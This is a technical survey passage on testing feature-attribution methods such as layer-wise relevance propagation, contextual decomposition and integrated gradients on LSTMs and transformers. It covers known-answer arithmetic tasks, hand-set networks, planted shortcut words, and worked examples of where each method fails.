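In a known-answer test, the experimenters build the data themselves, so they know in advance which inputs the network must use. They need neither human labels nor a linear model as a reference. Arras and colleagues built such a test from simple arithmetic in 2019. Contextual decomposition (CD) passed on addition but failed on subtraction.

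### Two numbers among distractors

Each step of a sequence has two slots. At two random positions, $a$ and $b$, the first slot holds a relevant number, $n_a$ or $n_b$, and the second holds zero. At every other position, the first slot holds zero and the second holds a distractor number. The network must output $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. The relevant numbers and distractors have absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and can be negative only in the addition task.

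The test adapts an older benchmark that uses markers to flag the two numbers. Arras and colleagues dropped the markers because it is unclear what score a marker should receive.

The experimenters used the smallest possible LSTM, with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. They trained it on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested it on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Only about half of the addition networks and a third of the subtraction networks converged to a good solution. The experimenters kept 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so they could attribute a wrong score to the explanation method rather than to a badly trained model.

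A correct explanation of a subtraction gives $n_a$ to the first number, $-n_b$ to the second and zero to the distractors. Arras and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between each number and its score, which should be +100% for the first and −100% for the second. They also measured the two numbers' share of the total absolute score.

### Passing the score backwards

Researchers first developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for feed-forward networks such as image classifiers. It assigns the whole class score to the output unit as "relevance", divides this among the units one layer below, and repeats the division until it reaches the inputs.

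Suppose a unit computed the sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has received relevance $R_j$. Each lower unit then receives a share in proportion to what it added to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It absorbs a little relevance, and the bias receives a share too, so the word scores add up only approximately to the class score. Relevance passes through $\tanh$ and $\sigma$ unchanged. Scoring every word in the text takes one forward and one backward pass.

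An LSTM also multiplies, and the rule for sums does not apply to products. In each product one factor is a gate and the other is a signal, meaning the candidate or the memory. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed to give the signal everything:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

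They argued that this "signal takes all" rule still accounts for the gate. A nearly closed gate makes the product small on the forward pass, so the product receives little relevance from above.

The chief competing rule shares the relevance in proportion to the two factors:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \frac{z_g}{z_g + z_s}\, R_{\text{product}}, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = \frac{z_s}{z_g + z_s}\, R_{\text{product}}$$

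Proportional shares make sense for a sum but not for a product. If an open gate of 1 multiplies a candidate of 0.02, the gate receives 98 per cent of the relevance, although it only let the candidate through. The signal can also be negative while the gate is always positive, so a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.49 receive 50 and −49 times the relevance. On film reviews, Arras and colleagues had to raise $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.2 to keep the proportional rule numerically stable.

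*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives a more formal argument for signal takes all. The product $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$ is zero only where the signal is zero, because a sigmoid never reaches zero. The paper explains the product's value by comparing it with the value at the nearest point where the product is zero. The gate is the same at both points, so the signal accounts for the whole difference. The argument is exact if a linear function replaces $\tanh$, and approximate for the standard LSTM.

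### The results

The table gives averages over the 50 networks for each task, in per cent.

| Method | Addition: $n_a$ | Addition: $n_b$ | Addition: share on both | Subtraction: $n_a$ | Subtraction: $n_b$ | Subtraction: share on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient times input | 99.960 | 99.954 | 99.68 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
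| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.92 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Occlusion | 99.990 | 99.990 | 99.82 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

CD has the highest correlations of any method on addition. On subtraction, its correlation with the first number has the wrong sign, and half of its total score falls on distractors. The subtraction results vary widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the first number. Arras and colleagues had adjusted the released CD code so that a one-word phrase ended at its own word, which improved CD's results in all their experiments. An obvious mistake in applying the method is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results on subtraction.

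The proportional rule and two variants that Arras and colleagues tried all fail on both tasks. One variant splits the relevance equally, and the other splits it according to absolute size.

Order matters in subtraction but not in addition. A network can add by keeping its gates permanently open and summing everything in the first slot. To subtract, it must treat the second number differently from the first.

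### One subtraction, step by step

A made-up network with one memory cell shows how CD can go wrong here. It fits within the same 17 parameters. Let $u_t$ be the slot for numbers that count toward the answer and $v_t$ the slot for distractors.

$$i_t = \sigma(20(u_t - v_t)), \qquad f_t = \sigma(20(v_t - u_t)), \qquad g_t = \tanh(-0.1u_t - h_{t-1})$$

The output gate stays open, and the output is ten times the last hidden state. When a relevant number arrives, the input gate opens, the forget gate closes, and the candidate replaces the memory. When a distractor arrives, the gates do the opposite and the memory stays as it was. The candidate contains both the new number and the old state with their signs reversed. The first number therefore enters the memory as $-0.1n_a$, and the second turns this into $0.1n_a - 0.1n_b$. The network subtracts correctly wherever the two numbers appear in the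 sequence.

Let the sequence be 0.8, a distractor of 0.7, and then 0.6. The memory holds −0.08, −0.08 and 0.02 in turn, and the output is 0.2. (For numbers this small $\tanh$ is almost a straight line, so the rounded values here ignore its bend.)

LRP starts with a relevance of 0.2. The forget gate is closed at the last step, so all of this relevance passes to the candidate, whose sum is $-0.06 + 0.08 = 0.02$. The second number receives $-0.06/0.02 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. The old state receives $0.08/0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, which passes back through the memory to the first number, and both scores are correct.

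If CD's chosen phrase is the first number, the memory of −0.08 after the first step belongs entirely to the phrase. At the distractor, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, but CD counts the distractor's effect on the gates as an interaction because the distractor lies outside the phrase. CD lets only the bias's share of each gate act on the phrase's part, and with a bias of zero that share is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The phrase therefore keeps half of its old content, −0.04, and adds half of the reversed state, +0.04. Its total falls to zero and stays there, as it would with any other first number.

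| Method | 0.8 | Distractor | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| LRP, signal takes all | +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Gradient times input | +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Occlusion | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

CD's score for the second number is correct only because nothing follows that number. Adding one more distractor at the end would make that score zero too.

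The example fits Arras and colleagues' suspicion that saturated gates cause the failure, but the cause is narrower. CD fails when an input drives a gate to one extreme and the bias alone would have left it somewhere else. The gates in this network are always close to 0 or 1, but CD passes the phrase through gates of 0.5. A gate that its bias holds open does no harm, because the bias's share is then close to 1, and an addition network can keep its gates open in this way.

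These gates would equal 0.5 if both slots were zero, which never happens in the training data because one slot always holds a number. CD never alters the input, but its scores still depend on how the network would treat an input that training did not cover. Occlusion has the same problem more directly, because it gives the network such an input. Replacing the distractor with zeros leaves both gates half open, which erases the stored number and gives the distractor a score of 0.8.

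Removing the second number from this network's input also erases the memory, so the second number's occlusion score is the whole output, $n_a - n_b$. On the test data, that score would have a correlation of −71% with $n_b$, and the first number's correlation would be 100%. The trained networks averaged −69.0% and 99.0%, so many of them may subtract in much the same way, though two close averages are weak evidence for a mechanism.

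### Networks with hand-set weights

Saturation can also mislead LRP. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set every weight of several LSTMs by hand, so the whole computation was known, not only the right inputs. One network takes a string of a's and b's and outputs whether there are more a's than b's. Its memory goes up by a fixed amount for each a and down by the same amount for each b.

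If the string begins with equal numbers of both letters, the memory returns to zero at that point, and LRP gives every letter up to there a score of zero. This happens because LRP passes relevance to the old memory in proportion to its contents, so almost none gets through when the memory is almost empty. Hao varied how close the gates came to fully open. When they were furthest from it, 0.2% of the test strings had a beginning that LRP scored zero, and the network was right 90.1% of the time. When they were closest, 99.8% of the strings had such a beginning, and the network was always right.

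Hao also built two LSTMs for a second task, reporting whether a string contains a before b, b before c, c before d or d before c, with any letters in between. One network counts letters. The other simulates a machine with a few states and overwrites its memory at every step. The two networks always give the same answer, but the attribution methods give very different scores. For the state machine, LRP and gradient times input score only the last letter.

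Hao compared the methods by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring letter until no pattern remained. Choosing the best possible letters removes 42.7% of the string on average, and choosing at random removes 96.1%.

| Method | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |

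Integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result on one network and close to chance on the other. The task and the relevant letters are identical, so the difference comes from how each network computes its answer. Nobody knows which kind of network a trained LSTM is. Hao proposed testing CD in the same way but did not do so.

### From one memory cell to sixty

Arras and colleagues call passing the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that a method that fails with the fewest possible parameters is "generally a less suited method". They also report that the signal-takes-all rule performs worse on arithmetic when the LSTM has more memory cells, perhaps because the network then stores some of the numbers in its gates.

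In a game from the same chapter, an agent moves along a line and picks up a moneybag and coins, but the coins count only after it has the moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward. The signal-takes-all rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, because the network had stored the moneybag and used it only to open an input gate for counting coins. The proportional and equal rules, which had failed on arithmetic, both detected the moneybag.

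The one-unit network for "not bad" has the same structure, so the signal-takes-all rule would give "not" 0 and "bad" the full −0.091, as cell decomposition does. The rule probably succeeds on arithmetic because the trained networks carry the numbers in their signals and use the gates as switches.

In a larger LSTM, negation can act through more than the gates, because the hidden state also feeds the candidate. Arras and colleagues averaged LRP scores over 213 two-word phrases in which a negation preceded a positive word and the Treebank LSTM predicted "negative". For the class "negative", the negation scored +2.5 and the positive word −1.4. LRP credited the negation, so some of its influence must have passed through signals rather than gates.

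The deletion test on film reviews, in which CD did well, gives a more direct view of how the methods do on a network of ordinary size, with 60 hidden units in each direction. The experimenters calculated each method's score from changes in accuracy:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{change for the method} - \text{change for random deletion}}{\text{change for occlusion} - \text{change for random deletion}}$$

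If random deletion lowered accuracy by 4 points, occlusion by 44 and some method by 40, the method would score 90. A score of 92 therefore means that CD's choices lowered accuracy by 92 per cent as much as occlusion's did, after subtracting the drop from random deletion from both. It doesn't mean that CD found 92 per cent of the important words. The formula uses occlusion by change in probability, and occlusion by change in class score has its own row below.

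| Method | Most relevant words first, correct predictions | Least relevant words first, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal shares | −3 | 3 |

The paper gives standard deviations of up to 16 points for the first column and up to 5 for the second. The gap between LRP and CD is therefore too small to matter when the most relevant words are removed first, but LRP has a real advantage, 49 against 36, when the least relevant words are removed first. In that order, both methods still reach at most half of the reference effect, partly because the reference, occlusion by probability, takes the scores of all five classes into account.

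The arithmetic test correctly predicted the results for signal takes all and for the weak gate rules, which perform close to chance on film reviews. But gradient times input passed on subtraction and does only moderately well on reviews, while CD failed on subtraction and comes close to the top when the most relevant words are removed first. Subtraction depends on inputs that push gates from one extreme to the other at almost every step, which may happen much less in a sentiment LSTM. CD's failure is a reason to distrust it on tasks where order and switching matter, such as tracking a patient's changing state, but it doesn't show that CD's scores for film reviews are wrong.

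### Planting words in real texts

Arithmetic leaves open whether a method can find the decisive words in a text that contains many plausible ones. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted such words in three real datasets: the Treebank, film reviews from IMDB that are about ten times longer, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented words at random positions, and set the label according to one of these rules:

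- *Single word*: one invented word means class 0 and another means class 1.
- *Word in context*: those words decide the label only if a further invented word is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both words are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

They added the altered copies to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word rules, they also put one of the invented words into some original texts without changing the label, so the model could not treat every text with a strange word as a special case.

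Before testing any explanation, the researchers checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts whose labels depended only on the planted words, the LSTMs were right at least 99.8% of the time, and BERT at least 99.7%. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the LSTMs and BERT could not have inferred the labels from other words. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

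Bastings and colleagues then measured precision. If a rule uses two words, precision is the fraction of the method's two highest-ranked words that were planted. The table shows the results on the Treebank. "Gradient length" scores a word by the size of its gradient, without using the input's value.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
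|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input finds every planted word in the LSTM on all three datasets, but often misses them in BERT. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's residual connections, which carry values past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

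Rankings also changed with the rule and the data, even when the model remained an LSTM. On the long IMDB reviews, gradient times input fell from 1.00 for single words to 0.35 for words in context. For integrated gradients and words in context, a baseline using the unknown-word token scored higher than the zero baseline on the Treebank (0.87 to 0.72), but the zero baseline scored higher on toxic comments (0.95 to 0.71). All the figures come from one trained model and one run per setting, so small gaps may be due to chance, but gaps this large are less likely to be.

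Bastings and colleagues did not test CD or LRP. The two-word rules would be hard to detect with CD's word scores, which are meant to describe each word alone. Neither planted word decides the label by itself, so a faithful score for each might be close to zero, and only their interaction would reveal the rule. A CD phrase must be unbroken, and the planted words can be 50 tokens apart, so a phrase containing both would have to include everything between them.

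Precision measures only whether a method ranks the right words first. Unlike the arithmetic test, it does not check the sign or size of the scores. The planted rule also almost always holds, so the model has one very strong reason for its answer. An ordinary review gives an LSTM many weak cues, and a method that finds a single decisive word may still divide the credit badly among many minor ones. The test is therefore more relevant to a developer who suspects that a model relies on a giveaway word than to a doctor who wants to know why a risk score rose slightly.

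More recent known-answer tests use synthetic time series. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides a package that inserts a distinguishing feature at a recorded position in a background signal, so researchers do not have to rebuild such data for every study. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) scores explanations by perturbing the input and by comparing them with the known positions, which also makes it possible to check the perturbation measures.

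Knowing the real-world cause of an event is not enough for such a test. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) applies integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to an LSTM just after a disturbance enters a chemical process. The disturbance is known, but the LSTM may detect it from any sensor it affects, so a method that highlights a sensor other than the expected one could still be describing the network correctly.

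Some applied work also omits the gate rules that the arithmetic results depended on. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) uses LRP on a network with an LSTM layer but treats full backward propagation through that layer as beyond its scope. Instead, it divides each hidden unit's relevance among the input features according to the size of their weights. The formula includes neither the input values nor the gates, so a feature receives the same share of a unit's relevance in every record, even if a closed gate kept it out of the memory.

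## Verb agreement and nested phrases: changing what counts as a phrase's contribution

Contextual decomposition (CD) failed on subtraction because it ignored the effect of other words' gates on the chosen phrase. Murdoch and colleagues chose to ignore that effect when they designed CD. They also chose how to divide the output of a nonlinear function among the terms inside it, a step they called linearising. The LSTM does not determine either choice, and later researchers changed one or both. Their versions can give very different scores for the same network and sentence.

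### Fifteen products

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, let the analyst decide which products of gate and content count as the phrase's contribution. Their generalised CD first adds the current word to the phrase's part, $\beta$, or to the remainder, $\gamma$. It then splits each gate into shares for the phrase, the remainder and the bias. Multiplying the forget gate's three shares by the two parts of the old cell state gives six products, and multiplying the input gate's three shares by the candidate's three gives nine more. The original method assigns five of these fifteen products to the phrase.

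Jumelet and colleagues defined three other sets:

- *Phrase*: the original five products, plus any content from the phrase multiplied by a gate share from outside it. The product of two biases also counts when the current word is in the phrase.
- *Phrase without biases*: the same, but leaving out every product that involves a bias.
- *Biases only*: no word counts as part of the phrase, so the score comes from the biases and the network's starting state, as the sentence's gates let them through.

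The main addition is the product of the phrase's content and the gate share from outside the phrase. In "The keys on the table are", the form of the verb depends on "keys", but the network uses the words in between to determine when to produce a verb. The original method would discard the subject's information wherever those words helped to let it through, while the new set keeps it. The reverse product, outside content multiplied by a gate share from the phrase, still goes to the remainder. Jumelet and colleagues took this asymmetry from the signal-takes-all rule for relevance propagation.

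The two made-up networks from the earlier sections show what the addition does. In "not bad", "not" closes the input gate on "bad". The original method assigns this effect, +0.580, to the remainder, while the new set assigns it to "bad". In the subtraction network, the distractor holds the forget gate open, and under the new set, that open gate can preserve the first number.

| Score | Original CD | New phrase set |
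|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | −0.599 | −0.091 |
| "not bad" | −0.091 | −0.091 |
| Interaction in "not bad" | +0.509 | 0 |
| First number, 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Distractor | 0 | 0 |
| Second number, 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The new set gets all three numbers right, but the explanation no longer shows the negation. The score for "bad" is now its effect in this sentence after "not" has reduced it, so nothing is left over for an interaction. Analysts need the original set to study how negation works and the new one to follow a subject through a sentence. Jumelet and colleagues did not run the arithmetic test, so it is unknown whether their set would fix CD on trained subtraction networks.

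Jumelet and colleagues also changed the linearising step. They thought that counting the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, favoured the bias, so they went back to averaging over all orders. They noticed how much this mattered only after reviewers had read the paper, and published both sets of results.

### Singular and male by default

They studied a language model, which reads a text and scores every word in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It has two LSTM layers of 650 hidden units each, and its developers trained it on Wikipedia. Because the network has two layers, CD passes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the first layer to the second as well as from each word to the next.

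The first test used sentences like "The boys near the car greet", where a second noun stands between the subject and the verb. The model is correct if it scores the right form of the verb above the wrong one. Jumelet and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only part of each score, such as the part that CD assigns to the subject. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the right form scored higher.

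| Subject, second noun | Whole model | Subject | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

A plural subject is always enough to select a plural verb, while the biases alone select a singular verb almost every time, whatever the subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural one only with evidence from the subject. Frequency does not explain this default, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones.

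The apparent size of the default depends on the linearising step. When the bias is counted first, the last column drops from 72.7 to 14.8 for two singular nouns, from 60.5 to 14.3 for a singular subject with a plural second noun, and only from 100 to 82.7 for a plural subject with a singular second noun. Jumelet and colleagues point out that the contrast between singular and plural remains. But with the bias counted first, a singular subject usually no longer carries its own number, although the network and the sentences are the same.

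They overstate the plural results by describing them as showing a strong causal relation between subject and verb. Dropping $\gamma$ from a finished score only changes which terms are counted, and they never ran the LSTM with the other words' influence removed. The evidence would be stronger if they had altered the biases directly and found that the preference for singular verbs changed.

The second test examined which noun the model links a pronoun to, in sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". Both "he" and "she" are sensible after "because", so only the attribution can show whether the model connects "she" with "nun". Jumelet and colleagues built 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns and counted how often "he" scored above "she".

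| Nouns in the sentence | Whole model | Subject | Subject, no output constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men | 100 | 100 | 93.2 |
| Two women | 1.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 |
| Two stereotypically male jobs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two stereotypically female jobs | 84.6 | 92.8 | 75.6 |

When a sentence mentions two women, the model almost always scores "she" higher than "he", yet the subject's own score favours "he" in 77.2 per cent of cases. This happens because the output layer adds a constant to each word's score, 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", and a single female noun often cannot overcome the difference of 1.66. Without these constants, the subject's score favours "he" in only 0.8 per cent of cases. The nouns therefore do push the model towards the right pronoun, but an analyst who left the constants in would have reported the opposite for most sentences.

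For stereotypically female job titles such as "nurse", by contrast, the model still prefers "he", and removing the constant does not reverse this. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats stereotypically male jobs as male but does not treat stereotypically female jobs as female. Here the default does match the training text, where "he" is nearly four times as common as "she".

### A tree of phrases

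CD can score any phrase, but even a short review contains hundreds of them and a reader needs to know which ones to look at. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, arrange a selection in a tree. Their method, agglomerative CD, works upward from single words:

1. Score every word with CD and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the highest-scoring groups from the queue and add them to the tree.
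3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, and put the longer phrase in the queue. Its priority is its own score minus the score of the shorter group.
4. Repeat until the tree includes the whole sentence.

In one illustration, "very good" is strongly positive, and adding "not" makes it negative. A tree can also show where a prediction went wrong. One film review contained the positive phrase "a great ensemble cast" and a long negative phrase saying that the cast could not lift the film out of the ordinary. The LSTM scored each phrase correctly but gave the two together a positive score, so the mistake lay in how it combined them.

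Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 3 an interaction score, but unlike the interaction in the 2018 negation test, it does not subtract the new word's own score. When a neutral phrase gains a strongly positive neighbour, the priority is high even if the two do not interact. The tree is therefore good for finding phrases with strong sentiment but less reliable for finding words that change each other's effect.

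They also wanted CD to work on other networks, including image classifiers. These use layers that multiply their input by weights and add a bias, followed by a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rules modelled on the LSTM version worked poorly in deep image networks, so they wrote new ones. Let $p$ and $q$ be the phrase's part and the remainder after the weights have multiplied them, and let $b$ be the bias. The phrase's new part, $\beta'$, is then

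$$\beta' = p + \frac{|p|}{|p| + |q|}\, b \quad \text{(weights and bias)}$$
$$\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta) \quad \text{(ReLU)}$$

In both cases the new remainder is the layer's true output minus the phrase's new contribution. The new rule no longer gives the bias a separate share or averages over orders. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 and the remainder −1, so that ReLU returns 1. Averaging would give the phrase 1.5, while the new rule gives it 2, the value it would produce alone. This makes the linearising step simpler, but Singh and colleagues chose the rule because it worked better in practice and did not derive it from a definition of what the phrase's share should be.

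Eleven graduate students who had taken a class in machine learning tested the trees produced by agglomerative CD. In one task they picked the more accurate of two models from explanations of two predictions. The weaker model was a damaged copy of the stronger one. For film reviews, Singh and colleagues had shuffled a quarter of its weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. On the reviews, the students did better than guessing only with agglomerative CD and ordinary CD. Agglomerative CD's advantage was statistically significant over integrated gradients and occlusion, but not over ordinary CD. On photographs, the students did better than guessing only with agglomerative CD, and its advantage over the other methods was not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). Each result comes from only 33 answers.

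In the other task, the students ranked four explanations by how much each one made them trust a model. The tree ranked highest on reviews and photographs, averaging 3.5 out of 4 on photographs, and these differences were significant. But trust rankings measure plausibility. Picking the better model is a more useful test, because nobody can succeed at it with explanations that stay the same when the weights change. Even so, success shows only that the explanations carry some information about the model. For sentiment, the tree conveyed that information no better than plain CD, and its clear benefit was that the students preferred it.

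Singh and colleagues also made small changes to images of handwritten digits to fool the classifier, and compared the trees before and after. Depending on the attack, the order in which pixels joined the tree correlated with the original order at 0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 for trees built with occlusion. They take this as a sign that the trees capture fundamental features of the image. However, an attack succeeds by changing what the network computes, so a faithful explanation should change somewhat too. High stability could mean that the method ignores noise or that it misses the change that fooled the network.

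### Removing the influence of neighbouring words

Jin, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, argue that the subtraction behind an interaction score makes sense only if scores have two properties. *Non-additivity* means that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. *Context independence* means that a phrase's score does not depend on the words around it. If the score for "bad" already reflects the "not" before it, subtracting that score also removes some of the interaction.

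CD is non-additive but not context-independent, because averaging over orders brings other words into the calculation. In the one-unit network, "bad" scores −0.599 after "not" and −0.586 after a neutral word. This gap is small, but it can be larger in units closer to their limits. Agglomerative CD also depends on context, through its rule for the bias, which includes $\gamma$.

The solution that Jin and colleagues propose is to replace the neighbouring words many times and average the results. Sampling and occlusion, the simpler of their two methods, uses a language model trained on the same texts to write new neighbours. For each version it measures how far the class score $s$ falls when padding replaces the phrase $p$:

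$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, s(\text{sentence with neighbours } \hat{x}_k) - s(\text{the same, with } p \text{ padded out}) \,\big]$$

Suppose we want to score "bad" in "not bad", and the language model offers "was", "a", "really" and "not" as the word before it. If the first three leave the one-unit network's hidden state at zero, removing "bad" after any of them changes the output by −0.586. After "not", the change is −0.091. The average is

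$$\tfrac{1}{4}(-0.586 - 0.586 - 0.586 - 0.091) = -0.462$$

The result would be the same if the original sentence had been "really bad", as context independence requires. But the score now depends on the language model. If half of the model's suggestions had been "not", the score would have been −0.338. Some dependence on context also remains in long sentences, because the method replaces only a fixed number of neighbouring words. Jin and colleagues used ten neighbouring words and 20 samples.

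Their other method, sampling CD, keeps CD's passage through the network and changes only the linearising step. They run the sampled sentences through the network and record the input $h$ that each nonlinear function $\sigma$ receives. The phrase's share is then

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\sigma(h_k) - \sigma(h_k - \beta)\big]$$

In the earlier example with $\tanh$, a phrase contributing 2 next to a remainder of −1 received a share of 1.244. If sampling produced remainders of −1, 0 and 1, adding the phrase would change $\tanh$ by 1.523, 0.964 and 0.234, and its share would be the average, 0.907. This share no longer depends only on the remainder in the actual sentence, but each function is still treated separately, so the final score is not the phrase's average effect on the output. Sampling and occlusion avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs, so it cannot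 show where in the network an effect arises.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on the Treebank's film reviews, using an LSTM and BERT. As in the 2018 study, they correlated word scores with a linear model's coefficients, and phrase scores with human sentiment labels. "Phrase alone" means running the network on the phrase without any surrounding words.

| Method | LSTM: words | LSTM: phrases | BERT: words | BERT: phrases |
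|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Sampling CD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| Gradient-based Shapley values | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.599 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.489 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.307 |
| Agglomerative CD | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.370 |

The 2018 tests did not compare CD with the much simpler procedure of scoring the phrase alone. For sentiment in an LSTM, CD's splitting of the gates matched these references less well than that procedure, for both words and phrases. When the LSTM's task was to classify how two people or organisations in a sentence are related, CD did better than the phrase alone, 0.651 against 0.577. Jin and colleagues suggest that sentiment models cope better with fragments.

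The old objection to these references is stronger here, because a linear model over words tends to agree with any method that averages out context. The table suggests that the sampling methods measure a word's general sentiment well, but it does not show which method best describes how the LSTM reached a particular prediction. Their advantage over CD is also modest on the LSTM, though large on BERT.

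One further experiment does test the methods against a known property of the network. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with their labels reversed, so it learned to classify "good" on its own as negative. It classified whole sentences as accurately as before. Running this network on phrases alone gave word scores with a correlation of −0.38, while both sampling methods stayed above 0.60. Single words are off-distribution inputs for most LSTMs, and the experiment shows that a network's response to them can badly misrepresent its behaviour on full sentences. Jin and colleagues made this case extreme on purpose and did not report how CD performed on it.

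People ranked the new methods highest as well. For BERT on film reviews, they trusted sampling and occlusion more than agglomerative CD. For the LSTM that identified relationships, sampling CD did better than CD and the phrase alone.

### Training a network to ignore a word

CD scores can also be used to change a network. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the CD score of a chosen input moves away from a target, usually zero. CD is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to reduce this penalty along with the prediction error. In their text experiment, they added words to film reviews so that the words revealed the label during training but not during testing. Penalising the CD scores of those words improved test accuracy.

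Training with the penalty is no longer post-hoc explanation, and it depends on how CD defines a phrase's contribution. In the one-unit network, "not" has a CD score of exactly zero, yet removing it from "not bad" changes the output by about 0.5. A network trained with the penalty could likewise keep using a forbidden word if the word only opened or closed gates for others, because CD leaves such effects out of the word's score. Test accuracy is therefore better evidence than the lowered scores. If a network no longer makes mistakes when the giveaway word misleads, it has stopped relying on that word, whatever score CD gives the word.

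### From words to attention heads

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies CD to transformers, which have replaced LSTMs in most language work, and changes the aim to finding a circuit, a small set of attention heads that carries out a particular task. Each head computes how much every position in a text should draw on the others, then passes information between them. In place of a phrase, CD takes the difference between one head's output and that head's average output, and tracks this difference forward through the network.

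From the LSTM method they keep the two running totals and the rule that any product involving $\gamma$ goes to the remainder. From agglomerative CD they take the rule for biases. The new part is attention. A head compares a query from one position with a key from each of the others, turns the results into weights with the softmax, and uses the weights to average a set of values:

$$\beta_{\text{weights}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^\top \beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\, \beta_{\text{value}}$$

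Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Hsu and colleagues say that their equations involve no approximation, and as in the LSTM version, the two parts add up to the network's true state. But the softmax of the phrase's part can be far from the weights the network used. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 3 and 0, and both scores come from the remainder. The network's weights are 0.953 and 0.047. The phrase's part of both scores is zero, so CD gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5. CD then counts about half of the phrase's actual contribution from the first position and more than ten times its contribution from the second.

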